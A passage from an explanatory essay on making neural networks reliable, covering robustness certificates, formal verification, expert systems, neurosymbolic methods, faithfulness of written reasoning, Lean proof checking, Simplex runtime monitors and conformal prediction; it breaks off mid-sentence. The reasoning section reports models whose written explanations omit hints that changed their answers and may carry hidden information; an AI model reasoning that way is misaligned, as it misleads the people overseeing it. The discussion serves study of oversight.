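With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.32. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it applies to networks far too large for branch and bound.

The guarantee is probabilistic because we can't calculate p exactly for a large network and have to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If the network labels all of 1,000 copies "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a distance of about 0.62. An unlucky sample can still make this lower bound too high, and the guaranteed distance too large. The chance of that is up to 0.1%, so on average up to about ten in 10,000 such guarantees could be wrong.

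Reducing the chance of a mistake to one in a billion lowers the guaranteed distance only from 0.62 to about 0.51. Increasing the distance takes much more computation, since using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 raises it from 0.62 to just 0.95. Even the smaller number means running the network 1,000 times for each answer. Adding more noise gives a larger guaranteed distance for the same p, but it also hides detail that the network needs, so performance again falls.

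A guarantee in ℓ₂ distance is also weaker than it may look against an attacker who can change every pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, a guarantee up to a distance of 0.62 covers a change of only about 2.8/255 per value if all 3,072 values change by the same amount.

### Who can write the specification?

Verification has a more basic limit than speed, because it requires a precise statement of what the network should do. Engineers could state which situations call for which advice from ACAS Xu, but nobody can define a pedestrian or a runway in terms of pixels.

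Most proofs about how networks classify pictures cover small changes to examples that people have already labelled. If a picture is labelled as showing a pedestrian, such a proof shows that the network finds a pedestrian in it and in every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount, ε, per pixel. The proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step further along the road, because that changes many pixels by much more than ε. Engineers can also run a verifier on a new, unlabelled picture, but it can only show that small changes don't alter the network's label. The label may still be wrong, for example if the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a lamp post.

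Certified accuracy on new pictures is also a statistical estimate. Each proof is certain, but it covers only small pixel changes to one test picture. The claim that about 66% of future pictures will have such proofs rests on a sample, with the same limits as any other test result.

Formal verification is even harder for language than for images. A tiny change to a picture rarely changes what it shows, but replacing "two tablets" with "ten tablets" can turn a helpful answer into a dangerous one, so it isn't clear which texts should count as close to each other. There is also no agreed set of helpful answers to use as the property to verify.

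Verification can cover real-world changes instead of changes to pixels. Several benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe do this with a second network that generates pictures. In one, the inputs are the distance to a car and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks that the distance estimated from the generated picture matches the input distance. A few meaningful inputs replace thousands of pixels, which makes it practical to split the input range into smaller parts.

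But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a car in fog, the proof doesn't apply to cars in fog. Another benchmark avoids a generator by calculating how a room looks as a camera moves. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so these proofs are still far from covering a robot crossing a room.

Verification can rule out some serious errors without a complete specification. Engineers may not know exactly how long a worn aircraft part will last, but they know that more wear should not increase its predicted lifetime. Collins Aerospace supplied networks for this prediction task, and several verifiers settled all 62 verification problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A network that plans the output of power stations must respect the physical limits of the grid, whatever the best plan is. On this task, α,β-CROWN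 proved 62 of 69 properties and found 6 counterexamples.

These partial specifications work where physics or the system's purpose provides a rule. They are harder to find for perception. "A pedestrian doesn't vanish between two frames" is a reasonable requirement, but checking it would require knowing which pairs of frames show the same pedestrian.

The sentence filters in the first table are an attempt at a partial specification for language. One is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. The researchers took a question, generated versions with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each version into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing these points and used verifiers to try to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly.

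The proof covers the filter, which has about 4,000 weights, but not the language model that produces the numbers. A new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be failures that no user could cause.

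## What role is left for explicitly represented knowledge?

Before a verifier could check that more wear never lengthens an aircraft part's predicted life, somebody had to write that rule down. A rule like this is explicitly represented knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can read and edit and that a program can reason with. Until the late 1980s, most AI researchers tried to build whole systems from such knowledge, written as rules, logic or named concepts.

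*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) defends connectionism, as neural network research was then usually called, but it also explains why written knowledge is so useful. Many people can access it, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it and agree on the result, and novices can apply it with little experience of the subject. For example, a new airline employee can follow a written refund policy, a customer can dispute a decision by pointing to a clause, and a manager can change the policy by editing a sentence. A network's weights don't directly provide any of these advantages.

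### MYCIN

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice, usually from written rules. One of the best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and choose drugs to treat it. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes its three parts. One questions the doctor and gives advice, another explains the advice, and specialists use the last to update the rules. A typical rule, in simplified form, is:

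If the bacterium is rod-shaped, does not hold the Gram stain and grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.6).

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules that could identify one, then checked their conditions using other rules or the doctor's answers to its questions. The doctor could ask why a question about oxygen was relevant, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

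If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a)

so certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. Specialists could therefore add a rule without rewriting the others. But the formula treats the rules as separate pieces of evidence, and if both depend on the same laboratory test, the result is too confident.

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight meningitis specialists compare MYCIN's choice of drugs for ten patients with the choices of nine human prescribers, without telling them which were MYCIN's. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an earlier evaluation was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Such disagreement probably helps explain why 65% was a good score,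 comparable to the experts' own, though ten cases is a small test.

### Why rule-based systems stalled

Rules took a lot of work to obtain, because someone had to question specialists, turn their answers into rules, and find out which rules were missing or wrong. Buchanan and Shortliffe admit in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984) that MYCIN's development was "slow and not always in a forward direction". Writing rules for common sense may be hopeless. Asim Munawar of IBM said in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI* that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed", although a few researchers, such as Doug Lenat of Cycorp, still had hopes for it.

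The systems were also brittle, failing abruptly on cases their designers had not considered. Minsky observes in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that a rule can seem quite general within a narrow field, but exceptions multiply as the field widens. For example, Zech and colleagues' rule for finding hernias in radiology reports fails on "no hernia". A programmer might add an exception for the word "no", but the new rule would then fail on "no change in the hernia". Each repair is easy to understand, but nobody knows how many more the rule will need.

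Many everyday concepts are also hard to define. Minsky asks why engineers could build robots to assemble intricate machinery in factories but not to help with housework. He answers that factories restrict what a robot will encounter, while the objects in a home vary endlessly. Even similarity depends on the purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike to someone who wants to sit down, but perhaps not to someone who has to carry one upstairs.

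### Rules as approximations

Smolensky thought the problem was more fundamental than missing rules. People learning a skill often follow rules consciously, while experts mostly rely on intuition. He proposed that intuition works like a network, whereas AI researchers had generally assumed that experts follow rules unconsciously. In such a network, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. For example, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to form English past tenses, and it represented the word "go" as a large pattern over fine details of pronunciation, such as whether a rounded sound came after a front one and before a back one.

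If he is right, rules about everyday concepts can describe such a system, but the description will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. An exact description has to refer to the units and their connections.

The small model from Gao and colleagues that closes lists by averaging bracket marks allows a partial test. The rule "a nested list ends with two brackets" describes its output for short lists but not for long ones, where the model fails. The rule is therefore an approximation, as Smolensky expected.

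The example also suggests that he may have been too pessimistic about concepts. "It takes an average and compares it with a threshold" is a fairly exact description in ordinary words. But even in one of the models that Gao and colleagues built to be readable, most of the non-zero weights had no reliable short description. No one can describe the most capable models of 2026 at either level well enough to predict their mistakes.

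John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, favoured logic, but in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) he found a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to be worth exploring. His *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) add that networks seem to fix only one kind of brittleness. Networks can reach a partial conclusion when no rule fits exactly, but they lack elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a new fact without someone reworking the whole system.

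With a language model, an airline can now put a new refund rule in the instructions, and the model will usually apply it without retraining. But a rule-based program provides a stronger guarantee that the rule will be applied. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, even though the agents had been given the policy.

### Sentences made of parts

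Fodor and Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought requires structured symbols. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property of language they call systematicity. This is easy to explain if people build sentences from reusable parts. With 100 nouns and 20 verbs, the single pattern "noun, verb, noun" gives 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 sentences. Somebody who had memorised these from a phrase book could know one without knowing any of the others, but nobody knows their native language that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts are systematic too, so the mind must represent them as structures with parts.

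A network can behave systematically, but its basic design does not guarantee that it will. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents this challenge as a dilemma: either networks cannot explain systematicity, and so are not an adequate theory of thought, or they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, and so are not an alternative to such a system.

Current language models handle both sentences about John, although nobody programmed a grammar into them. This shows that people don't have to write the symbols by hand. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because training may have produced something like structured symbols inside the network, and they would count that as support for their view.

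The models are also less systematic than their fluency suggests. In 2024, o1-preview could unscramble "electroluminescence" but not "yummy". Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask whether such a mistake reflects a lack of knowledge or only a lack of resources. People struggle with some long sentences, but more time or a pencil and paper often helps, which suggests that they know the grammar but run out of memory. More time would not help the model that averaged brackets, because its method gives the wrong answer for long lists.

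They also argued that nobody can extend a network's memory without altering the network, since adding units changes its connections. Language models can avoid this problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which extends their memory without changing their weights.

### The case against building knowledge in

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and may even hold back progress. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers used to program computers to look for edges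 and simple solid shapes, but networks that learn their own features now do much better.

This happens because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two years, and that built-in knowledge lets a program match a general method that uses ten times as much computation. The general method will catch up within seven years on the same budget. After 20 years, that budget buys about 1,000 times as much computation, while the built-in knowledge is still worth a factor of ten, or less if it gets in the way. Sutton thinks search and learning are the methods that can use this extra power.

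The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested support Sutton's argument about performance. They were general-purpose language models, and newer ones were steadily more accurate, though their reliability rose much less. Go supports his argument less well than it did in 2019, because Wang and colleagues have since trained an opponent that beat KataGo in nearly every game. Sutton's evidence covers how well systems perform against ordinary opponents and on ordinary tests, so people who need a worst-case guarantee can't infer one from it.

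There is also knowledge that a system could not discover with more computation. An airline decides whether to refund a cancelled ticket, and it has to tell the model its policy. Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered about space, objects or chess, but his argument does not rule out writing down what people want.

### Fitting a function and modelling the world

A different argument for explicit knowledge concerns change. A network fits a function from inputs to outputs, whereas a model, in the sense that matters here, represents how the parts of a situation affect one another. Suppose a network learns to predict a household's daily heating cost from the outdoor temperature, and finds that it is 300 pence at 0°C and 150 pence at 10°C. This will probably work next winter too. An engineer would write

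cost = price × heat loss per degree × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

With the house at 20°C, the first two terms multiply to 15, and the equation makes the same predictions as the network. If the owner then insulates the house and halves the heat loss, the engineer changes one number and predicts 150 pence at 0°C, but the network still predicts 300. It could have learned about insulation only from data on houses with different amounts of it.

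The pneumonia network failed in Indiana in much the same way. It had fitted a relationship that depended on two hospitals, and it had no separate representation of the disease that someone could apply at a third hospital.

The distinction is less clear for language models, because their training text contains many written models of the world, including equations for heat loss. The car wash question tests whether a language model will use such knowledge without a reminder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly with a short prompt, so it could evidently connect the relevant facts, but it usually failed when the same instruction appeared in a longer prompt. An equation uses every term each time an engineer applies it, but nothing guaranteed that the language model would use every relevant fact.

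### Rules in the loss

Minsky thought researchers should combine the two approaches so that each made up for the other's weaknesses, rather than argue over which was best. One way to do this is to make written rules part of the loss. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, explain that current networks cannot represent all of first-order logic, the language of statements about "every" and "some". Logic Tensor Networks therefore keep the network's design and translate the statements into a loss function, with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

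Take the rule "every dog is an animal". If the network gives a picture a score of a for "dog" and b for "animal", one common formula for the truth of the rule is

min(1, 1 − a + b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the rule is only 0.5 true. Training then minimizes

ordinary loss + λ × (1 − average truth of the rule)

where λ sets how much the rule matters. The rule applies to any picture, including one without a label, so it can supply guidance where labelled data are scarce.

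The penalty doesn't determine how the network satisfies the rule. Training could raise the score for "animal" to 0.9 or lower the score for "dog" to 0.4, and without a label there is no way to determine which is right. The penalty also depends on the rule's average truth across the training pictures, and a network that follows the rule perfectly on 999 pictures and breaks it completely on one still averages 0.999. Nor does the penalty measure whether the rule holds for pictures outside the training set.

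A penalty can make violations of a rule rare, but some rules must never be broken. Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas gave Communications of the ACM the example of a bank transfer, in which money taken from one account must always appear in another. A better design lets the network choose only the amount and has an ordinary program subtract it from one account and add it to the other, so the total cannot change whatever the network has learned.

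### Networks that feed a solver

Another method uses a neural network for perception and a symbolic program for reasoning. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe a version based on ProbLog, a system for reasoning with rules and probabilities. In this version, the network can supply some of the probabilities.

Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the training data give only the total. For the first picture, the network assigns probability 0.8 to a 3 and 0.2 to an 8. For the second, it assigns 0.9 to a 5 and 0.1 to a 6. A program that encodes the rules of addition then calculates that the total is 8 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the correct total is 8, the loss is −ln 0.72 = 0.33, and training on its gradient raises the probabilities of the 3 and the 5. The network can therefore learn to read digits that nobody has labelled.

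The probabilities are essential for training. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed out in the same magazine article that training requires every part of a system to be differentiable, so that errors at the output can be traced back to earlier parameters. A solver that returned only "right" or "wrong" would provide no gradient. (LeCun saw no need for a special mechanism to handle symbols.) Calculating the probabilities can take a lot of computation, since two pictures allow 100 combinations of digits and 20 allow 10²⁰, but good algorithms avoid going through them all.

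Once trained, the system adds numbers of any length without arithmetic errors, which makes it more predictable. But the program can't detect when the network has misread a digit. If the network reads 99% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it will read all 20 digits of two ten-digit numbers correctly only 82% of the time.

Even when the rules of addition and the answers are correct, the symbols between them may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose the training data give only whether the total of two digits is odd or even. A network that classifies every odd digit as even, and every even digit as odd, will still get the right answer for every pair, because the two mistakes cancel. Anyone who reused this network to classify single digits as odd or even would get every one wrong.

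### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models face the same problem. They put named concepts in the middle of the computation:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

The network g turns an input x, such as a chest X-ray, into a short list of concepts c. A simpler model f uses only that list to predict the answer y. To train g, people have to label the concepts in each training picture. With 20 concepts and 10,000 X-rays, that means 200,000 judgements, so people again have to do part of the work that acquiring knowledge used to require.

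Suppose there are three concepts, each between 0 and 1, and f computes

score = −2 + 3 × (cloudy patch) + 1 × (fluid) − 1.5 × (enlarged heart)

and turns the score into a probability of pneumonia. For one patient, g estimates 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 0.75, which gives a probability of 68%. A radiologist looks at the picture and sees that the "cloudy patch" is a fold of skin. She sets that concept to 0, the score drops to −1.95 and the probability to 12%. In an ordinary network, no single number stands for the patch, so she could only accept or reject the whole answer. The correction applies to this patient alone, however. Unless somebody retrains g, it may make the same mistake on the next fold of skin.

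How much accuracy the model loses depends on what the concepts leave out. All patients with the same concepts get the same prediction. Suppose 40% of the patients in one such group have pneumonia. The best prediction for the group is "no", which is wrong 40% of the time. Now suppose a faint pattern that nobody has named divides the group into halves with risks of 10% and 70%. An ordinary network that detects the pattern can answer "no" for the first half and "yes" for the second, and will be wrong for only 20% of the group. Adding the pattern to the list of concepts removes the loss if a radiologist can identify and name it, but the loss remains if the pattern is one of the features that people can't see.

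A bottleneck model can also avoid the loss by passing hidden information through the concepts, which its designers did not intend. Suppose designers train g and f together on the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. For equally clear patches, g might output 0.95 if the X-ray is from Mount Sinai and 0.85 if it is from the NIH. A radiologist reads both as "yes". But pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays, so an f that is sensitive to the difference between 0.85 and 0.95 can use the hospital to improve its predictions. Those predictions then depend partly on the hospital, even though the list of concepts appears to give only medical reasons.

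This kind of leakage also interferes with correction. If the radiologist changes 0.85 to 1 because the patch is clearly there, she also erases the information about the hospital, and the prediction may change for a reason unrelated to the patch.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes most of the hidden channel. Training f on human concept labels instead of g's estimates does too, because f then never learns to use the hidden information. Either remedy may lower accuracy. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, because a patch to which g assigns a 55% probability becomes a definite "yes". When a bottleneck model matches an ordinary network, as papers in Rudin's survey report for some interpretable vision models, its concepts are therefore worth checking for information beyond their stated meaning. Designers should also test the concepts at a new hospital, because g could have learned to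 detect "cloudy patches" partly from a metal token.

### Reasoning in ordinary language

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Nobody has to design or label the concepts in advance, and the text can cover almost any subject. The text is also part of the computation, because each word becomes input for the words that follow. To that extent, readable representation has returned, through large-scale training rather than the work of knowledge engineers.

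Written reasoning can apparently make a difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always failing Jo's car wash question to usually getting it right once it had to reason in steps. But this doesn't show that the written reasons determined the answer. The instruction might have helped because writing more words gives a model more computation.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by editing the model's written reasoning. If they change a 14 to a 15 halfway through a calculation and the final answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that line. They can also add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and see whether the model changes its answer and whether it mentions the professor. Suppose the hint changes the answer to 40 questions and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them.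 In the other 30, a reader would see a plausible argument for B and not learn that the hint changed the answer. Tests with hints have repeatedly found such omissions, so a reader can't treat a bad reason's absence from the explanation as evidence that it played no part.

Such omissions are not very surprising, because developers mostly reward models for right answers, and an unfaithful explanation can accompany a right answer as easily as a faithful one. The written reasoning is likely to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when a problem needs more steps than those layers can carry out in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. Even then, the words might carry information that a reader wouldn't notice, as the concepts do in a leaky bottleneck. In some of the newest models, written reasoning has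 become a weaker guide to what the model is doing.

The text is also more useful if a reader can check it without trusting the model. If an agent writes that a ticket cost $400, that the policy deducts $75 and that the refund is therefore $325, an auditor can look up the price, read the policy and redo the subtraction without knowing how the network arrived at the figure. The auditor has no similar way to check a claim that the agent considered the customer's circumstances carefully.

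## Can a reliable system be built around an unpredictable network?

Engineers can build a reliable system around an opaque network by having another part of the system provide the guarantee. For example, an auditor can verify a refund by redoing the agent's subtraction, without trusting the agent. A small program can check the network's answers, or a simpler controller can overrule it when danger is near. The system can also pass doubtful cases to a person or compare several networks' answers.

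### Checking the output

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, because a program called a proof assistant can check every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a user states the theorem in a formal language and builds the proof with tactics, small programs that each advance the argument. The tactics produce a complete record of the argument from axioms to conclusion. A part of Lean called the kernel checks this record, so nobody has to trust whoever suggested the steps.

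An example is the theorem that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. One tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were n or less, it would divide n!. Since p also divides n! + 1, it would then have to divide 1, which is impossible, so p is larger than n. Thinking of n! + 1 takes an idea, but checking the steps that follow is routine.

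AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics for the current state of a proof and estimate how much work remains (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and follows the promising ones.

Training required far more formal problems than people had written, so a language model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did little harm here, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem overall, but it needed days of computation, far more time than the contestants had.

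The network's bad suggestions wasted time but could not produce a false proof, because Lean rejected them. A system with such a checker gives no answer where it would otherwise give a wrong one. Users can therefore rely on every proof that passes, even if the network fails on most problems and it is hard to predict which ones.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone translates the theorem above as "for every n there is a prime p", forgetting "larger than n", then p = 2 is a valid proof. Other slips are harder to notice. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a library of open problems written in Lean, whose maintainers ask contributors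 to report and fix incorrectly formalised statements.

Reading a theorem's formal statement is much less work than reading its proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026 in a 249-page document, with a formal proof for each. A reader who trusts Lean, the proof checker, only has to check the formal statements and the definitions they use, and confirm that the proofs add no axioms.

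OpenAI's release of October 2026 had weaker guarantees. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean.

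A valid Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may not match the intended problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling this problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, by 20 September, nobody outside the company seemed to have announced a check that the Lean statements match the institute's wording.

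Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found a different mismatch, between the Lean proof and the paper that OpenAI published with it. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. To illustrate the problem, they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to put the argument into Lean, it corrected the factorisation and produced a valid proof, even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

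This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only needs the theorem can therefore rely on the Lean proof, provided the formal statement is right. Mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results still have to check them.

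Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, like the hardness results for verifying networks, so people can still compare one theorem with its translation by reading both.

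Outside mathematics, useful checkers exist wherever somebody can state exactly what makes an answer acceptable. A program can check that a timetable never puts two trains on one track, or that a refund doesn't exceed the ticket price. It can't check in this way whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, because nobody can state exactly what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

### A simple controller that can take over

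Nobody can define good driving exactly, but engineers can state minimal requirements, such as not hitting anything. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, builds on such requirements. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks for danger and, when necessary, hands control to a simple safe controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), engineers verify the monitor and the safe controller instead of the complex controller, which can even be a human pilot. The safe controller only has to keep the machine out of danger, not do the complex controller's job.

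The main concept is a recoverable state, one from which the safe controller can always keep the machine safe. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and the safe controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At speed v, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least v²/10 metres away.

The monitor has to act a little earlier because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over when the obstacle is closer than about 43.2 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common approach, in which engineers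 shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

This calculation uses facts about the car and the road but none about the network, so the car would still stop in time even if an attacker had completely fooled the network. If rain halves the car's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, however, the car needs about 84 metres to stop, and a monitor set for dry roads will act far too late.

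Engineers therefore have to assume the worst road they expect, and the car loses performance on every better one. Suppose its sensors have a range of 60 metres and it must always be able to stop within that distance. However skilful its network, the car can drive at about 85 km/h with the dry-road setting but only about 60 km/h with the wet-road setting, even when the road is dry.

More computation can recover some of the loss. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that repeatedly calculates every position the car could reach in the near future. It switches controllers only if this region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. The calculation has to finish before the danger arrives, and it is only as accurate as its model of how the vehicles move.

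In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a cautious monitor can end the network's contribution early. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the network and retrain it on the commands that caused the switch. They tested this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

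The safe controller can itself be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the machine runs. The system accepts a command only if the backup controller can supply a plan for what to do afterwards and the monitor finds that plan safe. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed. The system provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the model of the aircraft, so here too the guarantee comes from knowledge of the physical system.

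*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the switching rule has to suit the particular machine. There must also be something safe to switch to. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The monitor also has to detect the danger. If it gets the distance to a pedestrian from a camera and a network, and the network fails to detect her, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. Simplex therefore protects against bad decisions much better than against bad perception.

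Software that does office work can use a similar arrangement. For example, an airline can let a software agent issue small refunds but require a person to approve large ones. But no measure comparable to braking distance shows how close a conversation is to causing harm.

### Referring the doubtful cases

No checker or safe controller exists for an X-ray, but the system can abstain and send the image to a radiologist. Rabanser and colleagues see the purpose of stated confidence as letting users decide whether to act on an answer, verify it or defer to somebody else.

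Suppose a network reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong. The hospital refers the 200 with the lowest confidence to a radiologist, and these include 40 of the errors. That leaves 10 errors in the network's remaining 800 cases, so its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. If the hospital had chosen the 200 at random, they would have included about 10 errors, and the error rate would have stayed at 5%.

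Referring cases takes up the radiologist's time, and the network was right in 160 of the 200 referred cases anyway. The radiologist may also make mistakes, especially if the doubtful images are hard for people too. If she gets 10% of them wrong, the hospital makes 30 errors in total, compared with 50 if it relied on the network alone and 10 if she made no mistakes.

The benefit depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If we count only whether a case was referred, the example implies a discrimination score of about 0.82. The most accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' tests scored 0.54. At that score, the 200 referrals would contain only about 14 errors, hardly more than if they were chosen at random.

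Designers can train a second network to estimate where the first is worth trusting. Bi (2026), in *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, assumes that the inputs are informative about the answer in some cases and useless in others. With w(x) as the chance that case x is of the informative kind, the probability of answer y is

w(x) × p₁(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) × p₀(y)

The first network learns p₁, the second learns w, and p₀ is a fixed guess that ignores the input. Nobody labels the training cases as informative or useless, so the program estimates which are informative as it trains. Suppose w is 0.8 for a case and p₀ gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If the first network gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the program raises its estimate that the case is informative to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. If the first network gives it only 0.1, the estimate drops to 44%, and the case counts for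 less in that network's next update.

In Bi's illustration, a classifier that is 74% accurate overall does well in the middle of the data, where the inputs are informative, but much worse elsewhere. A hospital could use w to refer the cases in which the X-ray doesn't show enough to decide. But both networks learn from the same data, so for a patient unlike any in the training set, the second network's estimate may be as unfounded as the first network's answer.

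### Conformal prediction

Confidence scores usually come without a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by giving a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. The hospital first sets aside some cases that the network did not train on and whose right answers it knows, say 999. For each one it computes

s = 1 − (the probability the network gave to the right answer)

and sorts the results. To be right 95% of the time, it takes the 950th smallest score as its threshold. Suppose that this is 0.8. For each new patient, the set then contains every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives pneumonia 0.70, heart failure 0.25 and a healthy chest 0.05, the set is pneumonia and heart failure, and the hospital refers the patient. If it gives pneumonia 0.97, the set contains only pneumonia.

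This works because, if the new patient comes from the same source as the 999, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, and whenever it is, the right diagnosis is in the set. This holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is, though a poor network produces larger sets and so more referrals.

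However, the 95% is an average over all patients. Out of every 1,000 patients, the sets could contain the right answer for 99% of the 800 easiest and only 79% of the 200 hardest. The error rate among the diagnoses the hospital accepts can also be higher than 5%. If half of the sets contain a single diagnosis, and all the misses fall among those, then 10% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong.

The guarantee's main weakness is its assumption that future patients resemble past ones. Suppose the sets include the right answer for 95.2% of patients without pneumonia but only 75% of those with it. At the NIH, where 1.2% of the X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study showed pneumonia, the sets would include the right answer for 95% of patients overall. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% did, that figure would fall to 88%, even if the network performed equally well on each group at both hospitals. A hospital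 can restore the guarantee by repeating the procedure with its own recent cases, but it needs the right answers for them, and it may not notice immediately that its patients have changed. An attacker who alters images breaks the assumption completely.

### Several networks instead of one

Redundancy is the oldest of these ideas. Aircraft carry duplicate parts because both copies rarely fail at once. If two networks are each wrong in 1% of cases, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases.

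Without independence, the chance that both are wrong is

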